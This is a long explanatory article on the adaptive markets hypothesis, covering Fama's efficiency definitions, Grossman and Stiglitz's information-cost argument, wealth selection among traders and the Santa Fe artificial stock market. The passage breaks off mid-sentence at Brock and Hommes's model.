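# The adaptive markets hypothesis: market efficiency as the result of competition among changing strategies

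## What an efficient market is, and why no market can be perfectly efficient

The adaptive markets hypothesis is a theory in financial economics about market efficiency, which is how well prices reflect information. Andrew Lo, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, proposed it in 2004. He argued that efficiency varies with market conditions and with the number and kinds of participants. He was responding to the older efficient markets hypothesis (EMH), which holds that prices reflect all available information, so no one can use that information to earn abnormal profits, meaning profits beyond a fair reward for risk. Lo's reasoning may also apply to AI systems, because training, like competition among traders, keeps what performs well in one environment, and the environment can then change.

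In a joke economists tell about the EMH, an economist's friend spots a $100 bill on the pavement and bends to pick it up. The economist says not to bother, because if the bill were real, somebody would have taken it already.

The economist in the joke is mostly right. Busy pavements have almost no $100 bills on them because, as he reasons, people want them and can easily pick them up. Similarly, a share that everybody can see is worth $100 will not sell for $90 for long. But he forgets that somebody has to look, and if every passer-by reasoned as he does, the bill would stay where it is.

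### What it means for a price to reflect information

The standard definition comes from the Chicago economist Eugene Fama, whose *Efficient Capital Markets* (1970) called a market efficient if its prices always "fully reflect" the available information. Chicago Booth's *Eugene Fama, Efficient Markets, and the Nobel Prize* explains that competition produces this result. If the price does not yet reflect a signal of high future value, traders buy until it does. An efficient price can still turn out to be badly wrong, as long as nobody could have known better at the time.

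Fama grouped tests of market efficiency by the kind of information they concern, and reference works such as Econlib's *Efficient Capital Markets* now describe three corresponding forms of efficiency. In a weak-form efficient market, past prices do not help anyone earn abnormal profits. In a semi-strong-form efficient market, no public information helps, including earnings reports and stock splits. In a strong-form efficient market, even private information, such as what a company's directors know before they announce it, does not help.

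In *Proof that Properly Anticipated Prices Fluctuate Randomly* (1965), Paul Samuelson deduced from a general model the surprising consequence that the next change in a price is uncorrelated with the changes before it. An example shows why. Suppose a contract pays $100 on Wednesday if a regulator approves a new drug, and nothing otherwise. Ignore interest and any reward for risk. On Tuesday the company will publish a trial result, which is equally likely to be good or bad. A good result would put the chance of approval at 80%, a bad one at 20%.

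- On Monday the contract is worth $50, halfway between the $80 and the $20 that it may be worth the next day.
- On Tuesday it jumps to $80 or drops to $20. From $80, Wednesday brings a gain of $20 with a chance of 80% or a loss of $80 with a chance of 20%, which averages out at zero. From $20 the average is zero as well.

So Tuesday's move, though large, doesn't help a trader decide whether to buy or sell for Wednesday. Now suppose traders react slowly, so a good result raises the price only to $65 and a bad one lowers it only to $35. After good news, the contract is $15 too cheap. Anyone who notices will buy, which pushes the price towards $80. Until someone notices, though, a price move tends to be followed by another in the same direction.

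The usual measure of such a pattern is autocorrelation, the correlation of an asset's return with an earlier one. The correlation between Tuesday's price change and Wednesday's is about 0.35 in the sluggish market and zero in the alert one. J. Doyne Farmer and Andrew Lo (1999) described the paradox in *Frontiers of finance*. Price changes are more random in a more efficient market, and the randomness comes from traders searching for patterns.

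Zero correlation is a weaker condition than independence. In the alert market, a good Tuesday can still make Wednesday more likely to bring a small gain, with a slight chance of a large loss, rather than a likely small loss and a slight chance of a large gain. Wednesday's average return is the same in both cases. The "random walk" of popular accounts also requires each change to be independent of the last and come from the same distribution. Fama treated it as a special case that efficiency does not require, so a market in which volatile days cluster together may still be perfectly efficient.

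### Why tests of efficiency are hard to read

The drug example left out risk, which real investors take into account. They require a higher expected return on shares than on Treasury bills because shares can fall, so a predictably positive return need not be an easy profit that investors have missed. Fama's definition allows for this. If *r* is the coming return, Φ is the information available now, and E(*r* | Φ) is the return that investors require given that information, then the surprise is *z* = *r* − E(*r* | Φ). In an efficient market, the average of *z* given Φ is zero.

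The Sharpe ratio is a common way to compare return with risk. It is the average return minus the risk-free rate, divided by the standard deviation of returns. CFA Institute's *Sharpe Ratio and the Information Ratio* distinguishes a forward-looking version, based on expected returns, from a historical one, based on actual returns. If Treasury bills pay 3% a year, a fund that averages 9% with a standard deviation of 15% has a Sharpe ratio of 0.4. A fund that averages 15% with a standard deviation of 40% has a higher return but a lower Sharpe ratio of 0.3.

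But the Sharpe ratio does not show what return a given risk *ought* to earn, and every test of efficiency depends on that. Suppose a researcher finds that shares in small companies have earned four percentage points a year more than her model of risk predicts. The shares may have been underpriced. Or small companies may collapse in recessions, just when investors can least afford the loss, and the extra return may be fair compensation for a risk that the model omits. This is known as the joint hypothesis problem. A test of efficiency also tests a model of the return that risk should earn, so a failed test does not show whether the market is inefficient or the model is wrong. Fama raised the problem in 1970, and his 1991 sequel, also titled *Efficient Capital Markets*, treated it as the main obstacle to any conclusion about efficiency, more serious than doubts about the size of trading costs.

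The evidence he reviewed there illustrates the problem. Jennifer Conrad and Gautam Kaul had measured the autocorrelation of weekly returns on portfolios of New York shares from 1962 to 1985. It was 0.09 for the largest companies and around 0.3 for portfolios of small ones. Those figures rule out the simplest combination, an efficient market with a constant required return, but they do not show whether to give up the efficiency or the constant return. Some of the pattern is spurious, because small companies' shares trade seldom and their last recorded prices lag behind the news. An autocorrelation of 0.09 also means that last week's return accounts for less than 1% of the variance of this week's.

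Robert Shiller and Lawrence Summers pointed out in the 1980s that returns can show little autocorrelation even when prices are far from value. If a share worth $100 trades at $130 and the gap closes by 1% a week, the expected fall is about 30 cents a week. Ordinary weekly moves are several dollars, so a test on weekly returns would not detect the 30% error. Over several years, such errors should show up as reversals. Fama and Kenneth French did find autocorrelations of about −0.25 to −0.4 in three- to five-year returns for 1926–1985, but the strong pattern vanished when they left out the years before 1941. Even a firmer result would not have settled whether the market was inefficient, because the return that investors require may also swing over the years, which would make prices swing too. Fama leaned towards that explanation but conceded that the existing tests did not establish it.

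He thought the cleanest evidence came from event studies, which track prices in the days around an announcement. The required return over a few days is close to zero under any sensible model, so using the wrong model has little effect on the results. This evidence mostly supported efficiency. But event studies measure how fast prices absorb a particular piece of news, and a price can respond promptly to each piece while remaining far from the asset's value.

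### Somebody has to pay for the information

In 1980, Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz argued in *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* that perfect efficiency is logically impossible when information costs money. If prices already reflected everything research could uncover, traders would gain nothing by paying for research, so nobody would pay for it. But without that research, prices couldn't reflect what it would have uncovered.

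Their model has a safe asset and a risky one, whose payoff is *u* = θ + ε. A trader can pay a cost *c* to learn θ, but nobody can learn ε. All traders start out alike, and each decides whether to pay. Those who learn θ buy when it is high and sell when it is low, which pushes the price towards θ. The others try to infer θ from the price, but they can't do so exactly because the supply of the asset also varies at random, so a high price may reflect either a high θ or a low supply.

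This random supply is the model's noise. In real markets, much of the noise comes from noise traders, people whose orders are not based on information about an asset's value. They may need cash, or have mistaken a rumour for news. Fischer Black's *Noise* (1986) argues that noise makes trading in financial markets possible.

A trader is indifferent between paying and not paying when the cost equals what the information is worth to him. With the utility function that Grossman and Stiglitz assumed, that happens when

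*c* = (1 / 2*a*) × ln [ Var(*u* | price) / Var(*u* | θ) ],

where *a* measures his dislike of risk. The fraction compares the uncertainty left to someone who sees only the price with the uncertainty left to someone who has done the research. As the price becomes more revealing the fraction falls towards one, its logarithm falls towards zero, and the research becomes worthless.

In this example, θ is the content of a research report that costs $10 and accounts for half the variance of the payoff. The value of *a* is 0.0091 per dollar, and there is enough noise that when 20% of traders buy the report, the price carries half of the report's information (measured by the squared correlation between the price and θ). The formulas then give the following results.

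| Traders who buy the report | Share of its information in the price | Worth of the report to one trader |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | $38 |
| 10% | 20% | $32 |
| 20% | 50% | $22 |
| 40% | 80% | $10 |
| 60% | 90% | $5 |
| 100% | 96% | $2 |

If only 10% of traders buy the report, it is worth more than it costs, so more traders will want it. If 60% buy it, it is worth only half of what it costs, so some will stop buying it and rely on the price instead. The market is in equilibrium only when 40% buy it, because the report is then worth exactly what it costs. At that point the price reflects 80% of the information. A newcomer could not profit from the missing 20%, since exploiting it would cost as much as it earned.

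More noise does not make this price less informative once traders adjust. If the random swings in supply doubled and 40% of traders were still informed, the price would carry only half the information. But the report would then be worth $22, so more traders would buy it, until 80% of them had it and the price again carried 80% of the information. Grossman and Stiglitz called this exact offset remarkable. Cheaper research does make the price more informative. With the original swings in supply and a report costing about $5, 60% of traders would buy it and the price would carry 90% of the information.

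Without any noise, the market has no equilibrium. As soon as anyone trades on the report, the price reveals its contents, and each buyer would do better to save his $10. If nobody buys the report, it is worth $38, so somebody will buy it. This informal argument needs much weaker assumptions than the formal proof, which requires each trader to be small enough to ignore his own effect on the price. Grossman and Stiglitz could verify their general conjectures only for this one choice of utility function and probability distributions.

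Grossman and Stiglitz also found a gap in the earlier theory. In 1970 Fama had listed free information among the conditions that are sufficient but not necessary for efficiency, and had suggested that it might be enough for "sufficient numbers" of investors to have ready access. Grossman and Stiglitz replied that free information is also necessary if prices are to reflect everything. By 1991 Fama had come to agree that the extreme version of the hypothesis was "surely false", though he kept it as a benchmark. He thought Michael Jensen's version was more sensible, in which prices reflect information up to the point where acting on more of it would cost more than it earned. This is close to what Grossman and Stiglitz had wanted, since they meant to redefine efficiency, not destroy it.

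In place of perfect efficiency, Grossman and Stiglitz proposed an "equilibrium degree of disequilibrium". Traders in their model switch from uninformed to informed when that pays better, but the model doesn't show how the market changes over time. It describes the market only after everyone has learned what prices mean. If the cost of the report halved tomorrow, the model would give the new share of informed traders, but not the path to it or any reason to expect the market to get there before the cost changed again.

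### Efficiency as a matter of degree

If perfect efficiency is out of reach, it is more useful to ask how efficient a market is compared with others than whether it is efficient. Engineers rate a heat engine by the fraction of the available energy that it turns into useful work. A buyer may prefer a refrigerator rated at 40% to one rated at 35%, and nobody expects 100%. Farmer and Lo suggested treating the EMH in the same way, as an idealisation against which to compare real markets, such as futures markets with spot markets or auctions with dealers.

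The analogy is good, but efficiency is harder to measure in a market than in an engine. An engineer can measure both the energy that goes into an engine and the work that comes out. The counterpart for a market is the middle column of the table above, which can't be filled in without knowing θ, and nobody knows θ outside a model. Farmer and Lo left the choice of a measure to future research. Fama had already doubted, because of the joint hypothesis problem, that the degree of efficiency could ever be inferred precisely. Relative efficiency is easier to estimate, because an error in the model of risk may affect both sides of a comparison equally and cancel out. When the comparison is between two decades of the same market, this works only if the reward that investors require for risk has not changed in the meantime.

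## 1950–2006: whether losses drive mistaken traders out of the market

Grossman and Stiglitz described a market's equilibrium but not how the market reaches it. According to an older argument, it gets there because traders who misjudge an asset's value lose money to traders who judge it better. As the money changes hands, the better judgements have more influence on the price, even if nobody knows in advance which traders are right.

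### Selection without foresight

Armen Alchian, an economist at the University of California, Los Angeles, set out the general argument as it applies to firms in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950). Textbooks assumed that firms maximise profits. Alchian objected that this goal can't guide a manager who can't foresee results, since each choice could turn out in many ways. But he thought economists didn't need the assumption, because firms that make profits survive and firms that make losses disappear, whatever their managers intended. An economist who knows the conditions for survival can therefore predict what kinds of firm will survive.

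In his illustration, thousands of travellers drive out of Chicago on roads they pick at random, and only one road has petrol stations. Before long, the only cars still moving are on that road. Their drivers were lucky, though they may look far-sighted. If somebody moves the petrol to a different road, the cars that had stopped there start up again, and the traffic pattern changes although no driver has changed route. Both times, traffic ends up on the road with petrol because the drivers had chosen many different roads.

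In Alchian's account, a firm can survive without being good at what it does. It only has to beat its actual rivals, just as the fastest runner wins a race "even if all the competitors loaf". A long record may also be luck. He borrowed an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second, eight hours a day. Each pair stops when the winner of the first toss has lost his lead. After ten years, about a hundred pairs would still be playing.

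According to *One analogy can hide another* (2009), a history of Alchian's early thinking, evolutionary economists praise Alchian's paper for reviving their approach, while mainstream economists value it as a defence of the assumption he wanted to do without.

In 1953 Milton Friedman argued that economists could treat firms as profit maximisers because competition would remove those that behaved otherwise. He applied the same idea to speculators, reasoning that they push prices away from value only if they tend to buy when prices are high and sell when they are low, which loses money. *Noise Trader Risk in Financial Markets* (De Long, Shleifer and colleagues, 1990) quotes this passage and disputes it. In 1964 Paul Cootner extended the argument to market efficiency. He wrote that traders who forecast better than average would "accumulate wealth and give their forecasts greater and greater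 weight", which would bring the price closer to the true value (quoted in Blume and Easley's 2007 survey, *Market Competition and Selection*).

The argument rests on two claims: mistaken traders lose their wealth, and traders without wealth have no effect on prices. Economists took about half a century to work out when these claims are true, although both sound obvious.

### Why wealth shares follow Bayes' rule

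A simple betting market shows how selection among traders works. In each round an event either happens or doesn't, and traders can buy two contracts. One pays $1 if the event happens and costs *p*. The other pays $1 if it doesn't and costs 1 − *p*. Trader *i* owns a share *w*ᵢ of the market's wealth and believes the event has probability *b*ᵢ. Every round he bets all his wealth in proportion to his belief, so he spends *b*ᵢ*w*ᵢ on the first contract and the rest on the second.

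Let total wealth be $1. Whatever happens, the winning contracts must pay out exactly that dollar, so there is one contract of each kind. The price of the first contract is then all the money that traders spend on it:

*p* = Σ *w*ᵢ*b*ᵢ.

So the price is the average belief, weighted by wealth. If the event happens, trader *i* collects $1 on each of his *b*ᵢ*w*ᵢ / *p* contracts, and his share becomes

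new *w*ᵢ = *w*ᵢ × *b*ᵢ / *p*.

If the event doesn't happen, his share becomes *w*ᵢ(1 − *b*ᵢ) / (1 − *p*).

This is the same calculation as Bayes' rule, the formula for revising probabilities in light of evidence. Suppose a statistician is unsure which of several hypotheses is true. She gives hypothesis *i* the probability *w*ᵢ, and under that hypothesis the event has probability *b*ᵢ. When the event happens, she multiplies *w*ᵢ by *b*ᵢ and divides by *p*, the overall probability she had given the event. Traders' shares of wealth change in the same way as her probabilities, even though no trader changes his beliefs. Cherkashin, Farmer and Lloyd (2009), in *The Reality Game*, a study of betting games in which the bets can change the odds, use this equivalence to explain why wealth moves towards the traders with the best predictions.

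Suppose trader A believes the event has probability 0.6, trader B believes it has probability 0.5, and they start with equal wealth. The first price is 0.55. A's share of their total wealth rises from 50% to 54.5% if the event happens and falls to 44.4% if it doesn't.

To find out who wins in the end, it is easiest to follow the logarithm of A's wealth divided by B's, because the price cancels out of the ratio. The logarithm rises by ln(0.6/0.5) = 0.182 when the event happens and falls by 0.223 when it doesn't. If A is right and the true probability is 0.6, the average change is

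0.6 × 0.182 − 0.4 × 0.223 ≈ 0.0201 a round.

After 500 rounds the logarithm has reached about 10.07, so A owns about 24,000 times as much as B, and the price is 0.6 to four decimal places. Luck matters, because the logarithm has a standard deviation of about 4.4. But the standard deviation grows only with the square root of the number of rounds, while A's average lead grows in proportion to the number of rounds, so A almost certainly wins in the long run.

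With more traders, nearly all the wealth goes to the one whose belief is closest to the truth. Closeness is measured by the Kullback–Leibler distance, the average amount per round by which the logarithm of a trader's wealth falls behind that of someone who knows the true probability. For B it is the 0.0201 above. The closest belief may still be wrong. If the true probability were 0.7, A would beat B even faster, and the price would settle at 0.6 and stay there because nobody in the market believed 0.7. Selection would have picked the most accurate trader available, as in Alchian's race among loafers, but the market would still be inefficient.

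### When accurate beliefs win

A and B each bet in proportion to the probabilities they believe in. For someone who knows the true probabilities, betting this way makes wealth grow as fast as possible in the long run. Gamblers call this the Kelly rule, after John Kelly, who published it in 1956. Most people bet more cautiously than that, and they also spend some of their wealth.

In 1992 Lawrence Blume and David Easley studied markets in which traders follow various rules for saving and investing. If one trader's share of wealth has the highest expected growth rate, that trader eventually holds all the wealth, and prices settle where they would be if he were the only trader. Accurate beliefs raise the growth rate, but so does saving more. If A spends 3% of her wealth every round and B spends nothing, A's advantage of 0.0201 a round becomes a disadvantage of about 0.0103, and B takes over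 the market despite holding the wrong belief. A trader with correct beliefs who invests more cautiously than the Kelly rule can also lose out to one who, for no good reason, happens to invest in a way that makes wealth grow faster.

Alvaro Sandroni in 2000, and Blume and Easley in 2006, studied models in which traders choose how much to save. They found conditions under which survival depends only on the accuracy of traders' beliefs. Markets must be complete, meaning that traders can buy a contract on any future state of the world. All traders must be equally patient, and the economy's total resources must neither grow without limit nor shrink towards zero. Under these conditions, if some traders have correct beliefs, everyone else vanishes in the long run, regardless of attitudes to risk.

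Blume and Easley explain the result by imagining that the betting goes on forever. A is certain that the event will happen in 60% of rounds, and B is certain that it will happen in 50%. Neither sees any value in owning anything in a world where the other is right, so A sells B all claims on a world where the frequency is 50% in return for B's claims on a world where it is 60%. If the frequency turns out to be 60%, A ends up with all the wealth.

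The proof depends on resources being limited. In a complete market, traders keep trading until differences in how much they value a little extra consumption balance the differences in their beliefs. Over time, the probability B gave to what actually happened becomes tiny compared with the probability A gave it, so B must come to value extra consumption far more than A does. If A's consumption cannot grow without limit, this can happen only if B's consumption falls towards zero. In an economy that grows for ever, it could also happen because A consumes so much that a little extra is worth almost nothing to A.

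Real markets are incomplete. For example, nobody sells a contract that pays out if a particular person's wages fall in 2040. Blume and Easley's 2006 paper includes an example in which some contracts are missing and irrational optimists bid up the price of an asset. Rational traders respond to the high price by saving less, which drains their wealth until the optimists own the market. Emanuela Sciubba studied selection in Grossman and Stiglitz's economy, where information costs money, and found that traders who do not buy it also survive.

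### Profiting from a risk that one creates

Friedman had assumed that mistakes cost money. De Long and colleagues built a model in which they can pay.

The model has two assets that pay the same certain dividend *r* every period. Anyone can always exchange the first for cash at a price of 1. The second comes in a fixed quantity, so an owner who wants cash has to find a buyer. Investors live for two periods, buying when young and selling when old. A fraction μ of them are noise traders, who misjudge the next price of the second asset by a random amount with mean ρ* and variance σ². The rest are sophisticated investors, who make no mistakes.

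Without noise traders, both assets would be worth 1. With them, the future price of the second asset depends on the mood of the next generation of noise traders, which nobody can predict. A sophisticated investor who buys the asset at 0.90 can't wait for the price to reach 1, because he has to sell next period, when the noise traders may be more pessimistic and the price may be 0.80. So he buys only a little, and the asset stays underpriced.

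This fear of the next generation's mood drives the whole result. Noise traders make a perfectly safe asset risky, the risk makes it cheap, and a cheap asset earns a high return. If the noise traders are too optimistic on average, they own more of it than the sophisticated investors do and collect more of that return. Their expected return exceeds that of the sophisticated investors by

ρ* − (1 + *r*)²(ρ*² + σ²) / (2γμσ²),

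where γ measures how much investors dislike risk. The ρ* at the front is the gain from holding more of the asset. The ρ*² is the cost of bidding up its price. The σ² on the top line is Friedman's effect, since noise traders buy most when other noise traders are buying too, and therefore buy high and sell low. The bottom line shows how far the risk protects them. When their moods are erratic and investors hate risk, few people bet against them, and both costs shrink.

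So pessimistic noise traders always earn less than sophisticated investors, and so do extremely optimistic ones. Moderately optimistic noise traders can earn more, but only if γμσ is greater than (1 + *r*)².

A higher average return isn't the same as survival, as De Long and colleagues admitted. B's fate in the betting market shows the difference. Once A owns nearly everything and the price is 0.6, B's bets are fair. In each round his wealth falls by a sixth with probability 60% or rises by a quarter with probability 40%, so on average it doesn't change. Yet his typical wealth shrinks by 2% a round. The average stays level only because he becomes rich in a few very unlikely runs of luck. Firms face the same problem. Prajit Dutta and Roy Radner showed in 1999 that a firm which maximises the expected value of its dividends keeps only limited reserves, which a run of losses will eventually exhaust.

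Investors who live for two periods can't build up wealth, so De Long and colleagues modelled selection as imitation, something like a pension fund looking for a new manager. If newcomers copy whichever group recently earned the higher return, and dividends are uncertain, the noise traders never die out. If newcomers also consider the risk behind the return, the noise traders' influence fades. De Long and colleagues thought people usually look at returns and credit them to skill. In a much later model with two types of trader, from Zhang's *Persistence of Bounded Rationality in Financial Markets* (2026), the survival of the less rational type depends on how each type affects the other's profits.

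De Long, Shleifer and colleagues (1991), in *The Survival of Noise Traders in Financial Markets*, examined wealth directly. They assumed that noise traders misjudge how much returns vary and have no effect on prices. Such traders can, with a probability close to one, end up with a high share of all wealth, even though they take too much risk and spend more than rational investors do.

Their mistake helps them because it offsets their caution. Suppose shares earn six percentage points a year more than Treasury bills, with a standard deviation of 20%. An investor who wanted only the fastest long-run growth would borrow to put 150% of his wealth into shares. One who is three times as averse to risk, and knows the true figures, puts in 50%, and his wealth typically grows 2.5 points a year faster than bills. An equally risk-averse investor who thinks the variance is half its true value puts in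 100%, and his wealth typically grows four points a year faster than bills. He will probably end up richer than the investor who knows the true figures, though he is taking more risk than he would choose if he knew them too.

Blume and Easley doubt that this refutes Friedman, because the two kinds of trader never really trade with each other when prices are fixed from outside. If overconfident traders came to dominate the market, their beliefs would move prices, and rational traders might then be able to take advantage.

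### Influence that outlasts wealth

In *The Price Impact and Survival of Irrational Traders* (2004, final version 2006), Kogan, Ross and colleagues let both kinds of trader move prices. Their market has a bond and a stock that pays a single dividend on a final date. A rational and an irrational trader each start with half of the stock, dislike risk equally, and consume only at the end. The rational trader knows how fast the dividend is likely to grow, while the irrational one is too optimistic or too pessimistic by a constant amount. A trader survives if his share of wealth does not shrink to zero as the final date moves further into the future.

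If both traders have logarithmic utility, which leads a trader with correct beliefs to invest for the fastest growth, the irrational trader always vanishes. If both are more risk-averse, a pessimist still vanishes, and so does an extreme optimist, but a moderate optimist drives out the rational trader. The moderate range is wide. With a risk aversion three times that of logarithmic utility and a volatility of 15% a year, it includes anyone who overestimates the dividend's annual growth by less than nine percentage points.

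This seems to contradict the results of Sandroni and of Blume and Easley, since markets are complete here too. Kogan and colleagues attribute the difference to their other assumptions, that traders make no spending decisions along the way and that the economy's resources have no upper limit.

Kogan and colleagues also disputed the second half of the selection argument, the claim that traders without wealth have no effect on prices. The claim is exactly true in the betting market, because each bettor's belief affects the price in proportion to the bettor's wealth. They give an example in which it fails badly. A stock will pay a dividend between 0 and 1, and low dividends are less likely than high ones. All prices are in units of a bond that is sure to pay 1. Everybody has logarithmic utility, so they dread ending up with almost nothing. The stock sells for 0.50.

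Suppose a trader enters who wants 99.9% of the dividend if it falls below 0.001, and otherwise a fixed payment of about 0.001. A dividend that low has a chance of one in a million, and by their formulas his purchases take up only 0.3% of the market's wealth. But the price of the stock halves, to 0.25. Everyone else would now have almost nothing if the dividend fell that low, so they value a sure payment in that case very highly. About half of the bond's value comes from what it would pay then, so a share of stock buys half as many bonds as before.

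Something similar happens over time in their full model. In one calculation, the market runs for 400 periods, and a pessimist expects the dividend to grow by 0.5% a period when the true rate is 5%. By period 150 the rational trader owns almost everything. Yet over a wide range of outcomes the stock's Sharpe ratio, measured against the bond, is about 0.45, compared with 0.15 without the pessimist. He has this effect without borrowing heavily, by betting on disasters that hardly anyone else will cover.

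De Long and colleagues assumed in their 1991 paper that noise traders with little wealth do not affect prices. Kogan and colleagues found that they can, but it is harder to say how much this matters in practice. The effect requires investors who find near-ruin unbearable and assets whose value depends heavily on very unlikely outcomes. It probably matters more for the price of insurance against a crash than for the price of a contract on next quarter's earnings.

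### When the truth changes

In these models, the truth either stays the same or changes in a way the winner already understands. Real traders also face regime changes, which are lasting changes in the process that generates returns. Suppose the true probability of the event falls from 0.6 to 0.5 after A's 500 good rounds, so that B is now right and A is wrong.

The logarithm of A's wealth over B's now changes by an average of

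0.5 × 0.182 − 0.5 × 0.223 ≈ −0.0204 a round.

It starts from 10.07, so it takes about 493 rounds to reach zero, where A and B are equal again. The price hardly moves for most of that time, because B owns only 0.004% of the wealth when the change comes. Even after doubling his wealth several times, he has too little to affect the price. The table follows the average path. The last column shows what would have happened if B's share had never fallen below 1%.

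| Rounds since the change | Price | Price if B always keeps at least 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.600 | 0.599 |
| 100 | 0.600 | 0.593 |
| 200 | 0.600 | 0.563 |
| 300 | 0.598 | 0.518 |
| 400 | 0.587 | 0.503 |
| 500 | 0.547 | 0.500 |
| 600 | 0.510 | 0.500 |

During the first 300 rounds of the middle column, the market offers large abnormal profits. Anyone who knows the new probability can expect to earn about 4% a round by betting as B does, but B is the only trader who bets that way and has almost no capital.

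The longer A has been right, the longer the market takes to recover. Each extra round of success for A adds about one round to the time B needs to catch up, so after 1,000 such rounds B would need about 987. The Bayesian statistician would have the same trouble because she has treated the probability as fixed. She would need about 500 rounds of contrary evidence to undo 500 rounds of evidence for 0.6.

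With a wealth floor of 1%, B needs only about 225 rounds to draw level, however successful A was earlier. This is like a statistician who always leaves a 1% chance that the other hypothesis is true. The floor barely affects the market price while A is right, making it 0.599 instead of 0.600. Alchian's drivers were even better protected, because those who ran out of petrol kept their cars and could set off as soon as it arrived, whereas a trader who runs out of money loses the means to trade.

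Unlike A and B, real traders can change their minds, and they can borrow or raise money from people they convince. Alchian doubted that trial and error would help much, since a trader can't tell whether a new method is better than an old one if conditions changed between the two attempts. He expected people to copy whatever had visibly succeeded. Just after a regime change, they would copy A, leaving even less money invested according to B's belief.

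New money that doesn't follow the winners has the opposite effect. If some of the newcomers happen to share B's belief, they provide the floor, and the market readjusts in 225 rounds instead of 493. De Long and colleagues, who joked that a noise trader is born every minute, meant that such newcomers would keep prices noisy.

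## 1994–1998: computer markets populated by learning traders

Traders A and B in the betting market never changed their minds, so only a shift of wealth could correct the price. In the 1990s economists and physicists began to model traders who do change their minds. Each of these traders has several rules, tracks how well they have done, and acts on the best one. Prices in such a market sometimes correct sooner than they would if the correction depended on B growing rich, but not always. The event that A and B bet on didn't depend on what anybody believed, whereas a trader who forecasts next week's share price is forecasting what other traders will do, and they are revising their rules too.

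### The Santa Fe artificial stock market

The best-known of these models comes from the Santa Fe Institute, a research centre in New Mexico. Arthur, Holland and colleagues (1996), in *Asset Pricing Under Endogenous Expectations in an Artificial Stock Market*, argued that traders who differ can't deduce the right price. Next week's price depends on what traders will then expect of the week after, so each would have to know what the others expect the others to expect, and so on without end. Even the cleverest trader can only try out guesses and keep the ones that work. They also objected that the noise traders in De Long and colleagues' model never notice their mistakes. If a few did, the rational traders' knowledge of how noise traders behave would be out of date.

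Their market has 25 traders, a bond that pays fixed interest, and a stock whose dividend drifts around an average. Every trader has 100 forecasting rules, each consisting of a condition and a formula. The condition has twelve positions, one for each of twelve statements about the market. Six statements compare the price with the dividend. Four are "technical", meaning they concern only past prices, such as whether the price is above its average over the last five periods. The last two are dummies, one always true and the other always false. A 1 in a position means the statement must be true, a 0 means it must be false, and a # means it doesn't matter.

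For example, the rule `#####01#####`, with the formula 0.96 × (price + dividend) + 5, applies if the price is no more than 1.125 times the dividend divided by the interest rate and is above its five-period average. When it applies and the price is $80, the dividend is $10 and the interest rate is 10%, the rule forecasts that next period's price and dividend will add up to $91.40. Because $80 in bonds would grow to only $88, a trader who relies on this rule will buy the stock, and will buy more shares if the rule's past errors were small.

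After each period, the trader updates the score of every rule that applied, using a running average of the rule's squared errors. It then acts on the most accurate rule that applies. Now and then it replaces its 20 worst rules with new ones made from the other 80. Some new rules are copies of one surviving rule with a few random changes, and others combine parts of two. Holland invented this method, called the genetic algorithm.

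Arthur and colleagues ran the market for 250,000 periods at a time and compared two rates at which traders revised their rules. When traders bred new rules every 1,000 periods on average, the price soon approached its rational-expectations value, the price that would hold if everybody had the same correct beliefs. Technical conditions disappeared from the rules, and traders had little reason to trade.

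When traders evolved new rules every 250 periods, the price still followed roughly the same course, but with temporary bubbles and crashes. Technical conditions grew more common in the traders' rules over about 150,000 periods and then remained in use. Trading volume was three times as high, and volatility clustered in time, as it does in IBM's stock returns.

Arthur and colleagues' explanation was that traders' forecasting rules can confirm one another. Suppose several traders happen to adopt rules that forecast a further rise whenever the price has risen. They buy after a rise, which pushes the price up again, and the rules score well. If traders revise their rules slowly, nearly everyone else's forecast is still close to the correct one, and their trades bring the price back before many such rules can build up.

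In some early trials, they also took successful traders out of the market, froze their rules, and put the traders back much later. These traders then did worse than average because the others had changed their own rules in the meantime.

### A fault in the program

In *Building the Santa Fe Artificial Stock Market*, LeBaron (2002) criticised the design he had helped to create and had stopped working on in 1997. A trader's demand for shares does not depend on his wealth, so a rich trader moves the price no more than a poor one, and selection through losses, the subject of the older arguments, plays no part. Traders never learn from one another. The builders had to choose the twelve facts and their cut-off points beforehand, so traders could not discover others. A new rule starts with the average score of its parents before it has forecast anything. The size of the effects is also wrong, because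 extreme returns are much rarer than in real daily or weekly data.

LeBaron worried most about the revision rate. Nobody knows how fast real traders revise their rules, and if the results depend so heavily on it, models of this kind may never give firm predictions. He also saw no way for real traders to agree to learn slowly. Joshi, Parker and Bedau had calculated that traders in this market wouldn't, because each would do best to revise about every 100 periods. That is fast enough to make the market unstable, and all of them would end up poorer than if everyone had revised slowly.

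Ehrentreich (2002), in *The Santa Fe Artificial Stock Market Re-Examined*, found a fault in how the program randomly changed positions in a rule. When it changed a position, a # became a 0 or a 1 two times out of three, and a 0 or a 1 became a # two times out of three. Because nearly all positions start as #, the changes add many more conditions than they remove. These changes alone would fill half of all positions, whether or not the facts were useful. Traders who revise more often also make more of these changes, so technical conditions would be more common in the fast market even if they were worthless.

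After Ehrentreich corrected the fault, traders gave up all their conditions in the long run, at every rate of revision. To check that they could still use conditions when these were helpful, he tested them with a dividend that alternated regularly between two levels. They used conditions and forecast much better as a result. The technical trading in the original experiments was therefore probably a product of the fault.

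Learning speed still affected prices, but less strongly. Ehrentreich measured the errors in linear forecasts of each period's price and dividend from the previous period. In a fully rational market, these errors would have a standard deviation of 2, with zero autocorrelation and zero excess kurtosis, a measure of how common extreme values are.

| Average periods between revisions | Standard deviation of errors | Autocorrelation | Excess kurtosis |
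|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.08 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| 250 | 2.14 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| 20 | 2.23 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 3.40 | 0.49 | 9.05 |

When traders revise their rules every 250 periods, the rate that produced bubbles in the original market, the corrected market is nearly rational. It makes large errors only when traders revise constantly, and each error then predicts much of the next. This fits LeBaron's explanation that traders who revise slowly see enough data to learn what the dividend implies about the price, while those who revise very fast mostly adapt to what the others did last period. Ehrentreich also found that fast learners had an advantage only at the start, before the price reached its rational level, which weakens the argument that traders would be driven to learn too fast.

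### When the better forecast costs money

Traders in the Santa Fe market pay nothing for their rules, whereas Grossman and Stiglitz's traders have to pay for information. *A Rational Route to Randomness* (Brock and Hommes, 1997) models a market whose participants decide each period whether a good forecast is worth buying.

Their example is a market for a crop that nobody can store. Farmers must decide how much to grow before they know the price. A farmer can pay a cost *C* for a perfect forecast, or assume for free that the price will be the same as last season. The share of farmers who buy the forecast depends on recent profits through a logit formula, which economists often use to describe choices between options:

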